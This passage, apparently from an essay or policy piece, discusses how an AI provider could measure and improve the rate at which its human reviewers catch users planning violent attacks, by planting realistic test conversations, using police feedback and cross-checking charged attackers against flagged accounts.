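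A better way to estimate how many plotters reviewers miss is to plant test cases in their queue. A provider could write realistic conversations or adapt old ones. Airport security services already do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. If reviewers caught 40 out of 50 planted cases, their true detection rate for such cases would probably be between two-thirds and nine-tenths.

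Planting fake cases would also make the target less rare for reviewers. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that after short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, people missed fewer targets when they became rare again. The planted cases have to be convincing, because reviewers who learn to spot the fakes will do well on the test but no better on real users. Someone also has to stop fake cases before they reach the police.

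The Secret Service recommends that police units meet regularly to review old cases and practice on invented scenarios, even when they have no open cases. A provider's team with a backlog will find that hard to justify on any given day. But reviewers who never learn how their cases turned out can get faster over the years without getting more accurate.

Police feedback can correct only some of the reviewers' mistakes, because officers report back only on the people they were told about. To learn whether reviewers wrongly dismissed a user, the provider would have to check the names of people charged with serious attacks against the accounts it had flagged, where the law and its own retention rules allow. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account after her name became public. Routine checks would find only the misses that ended in a known attack, but reviewers most need to study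 those cases.
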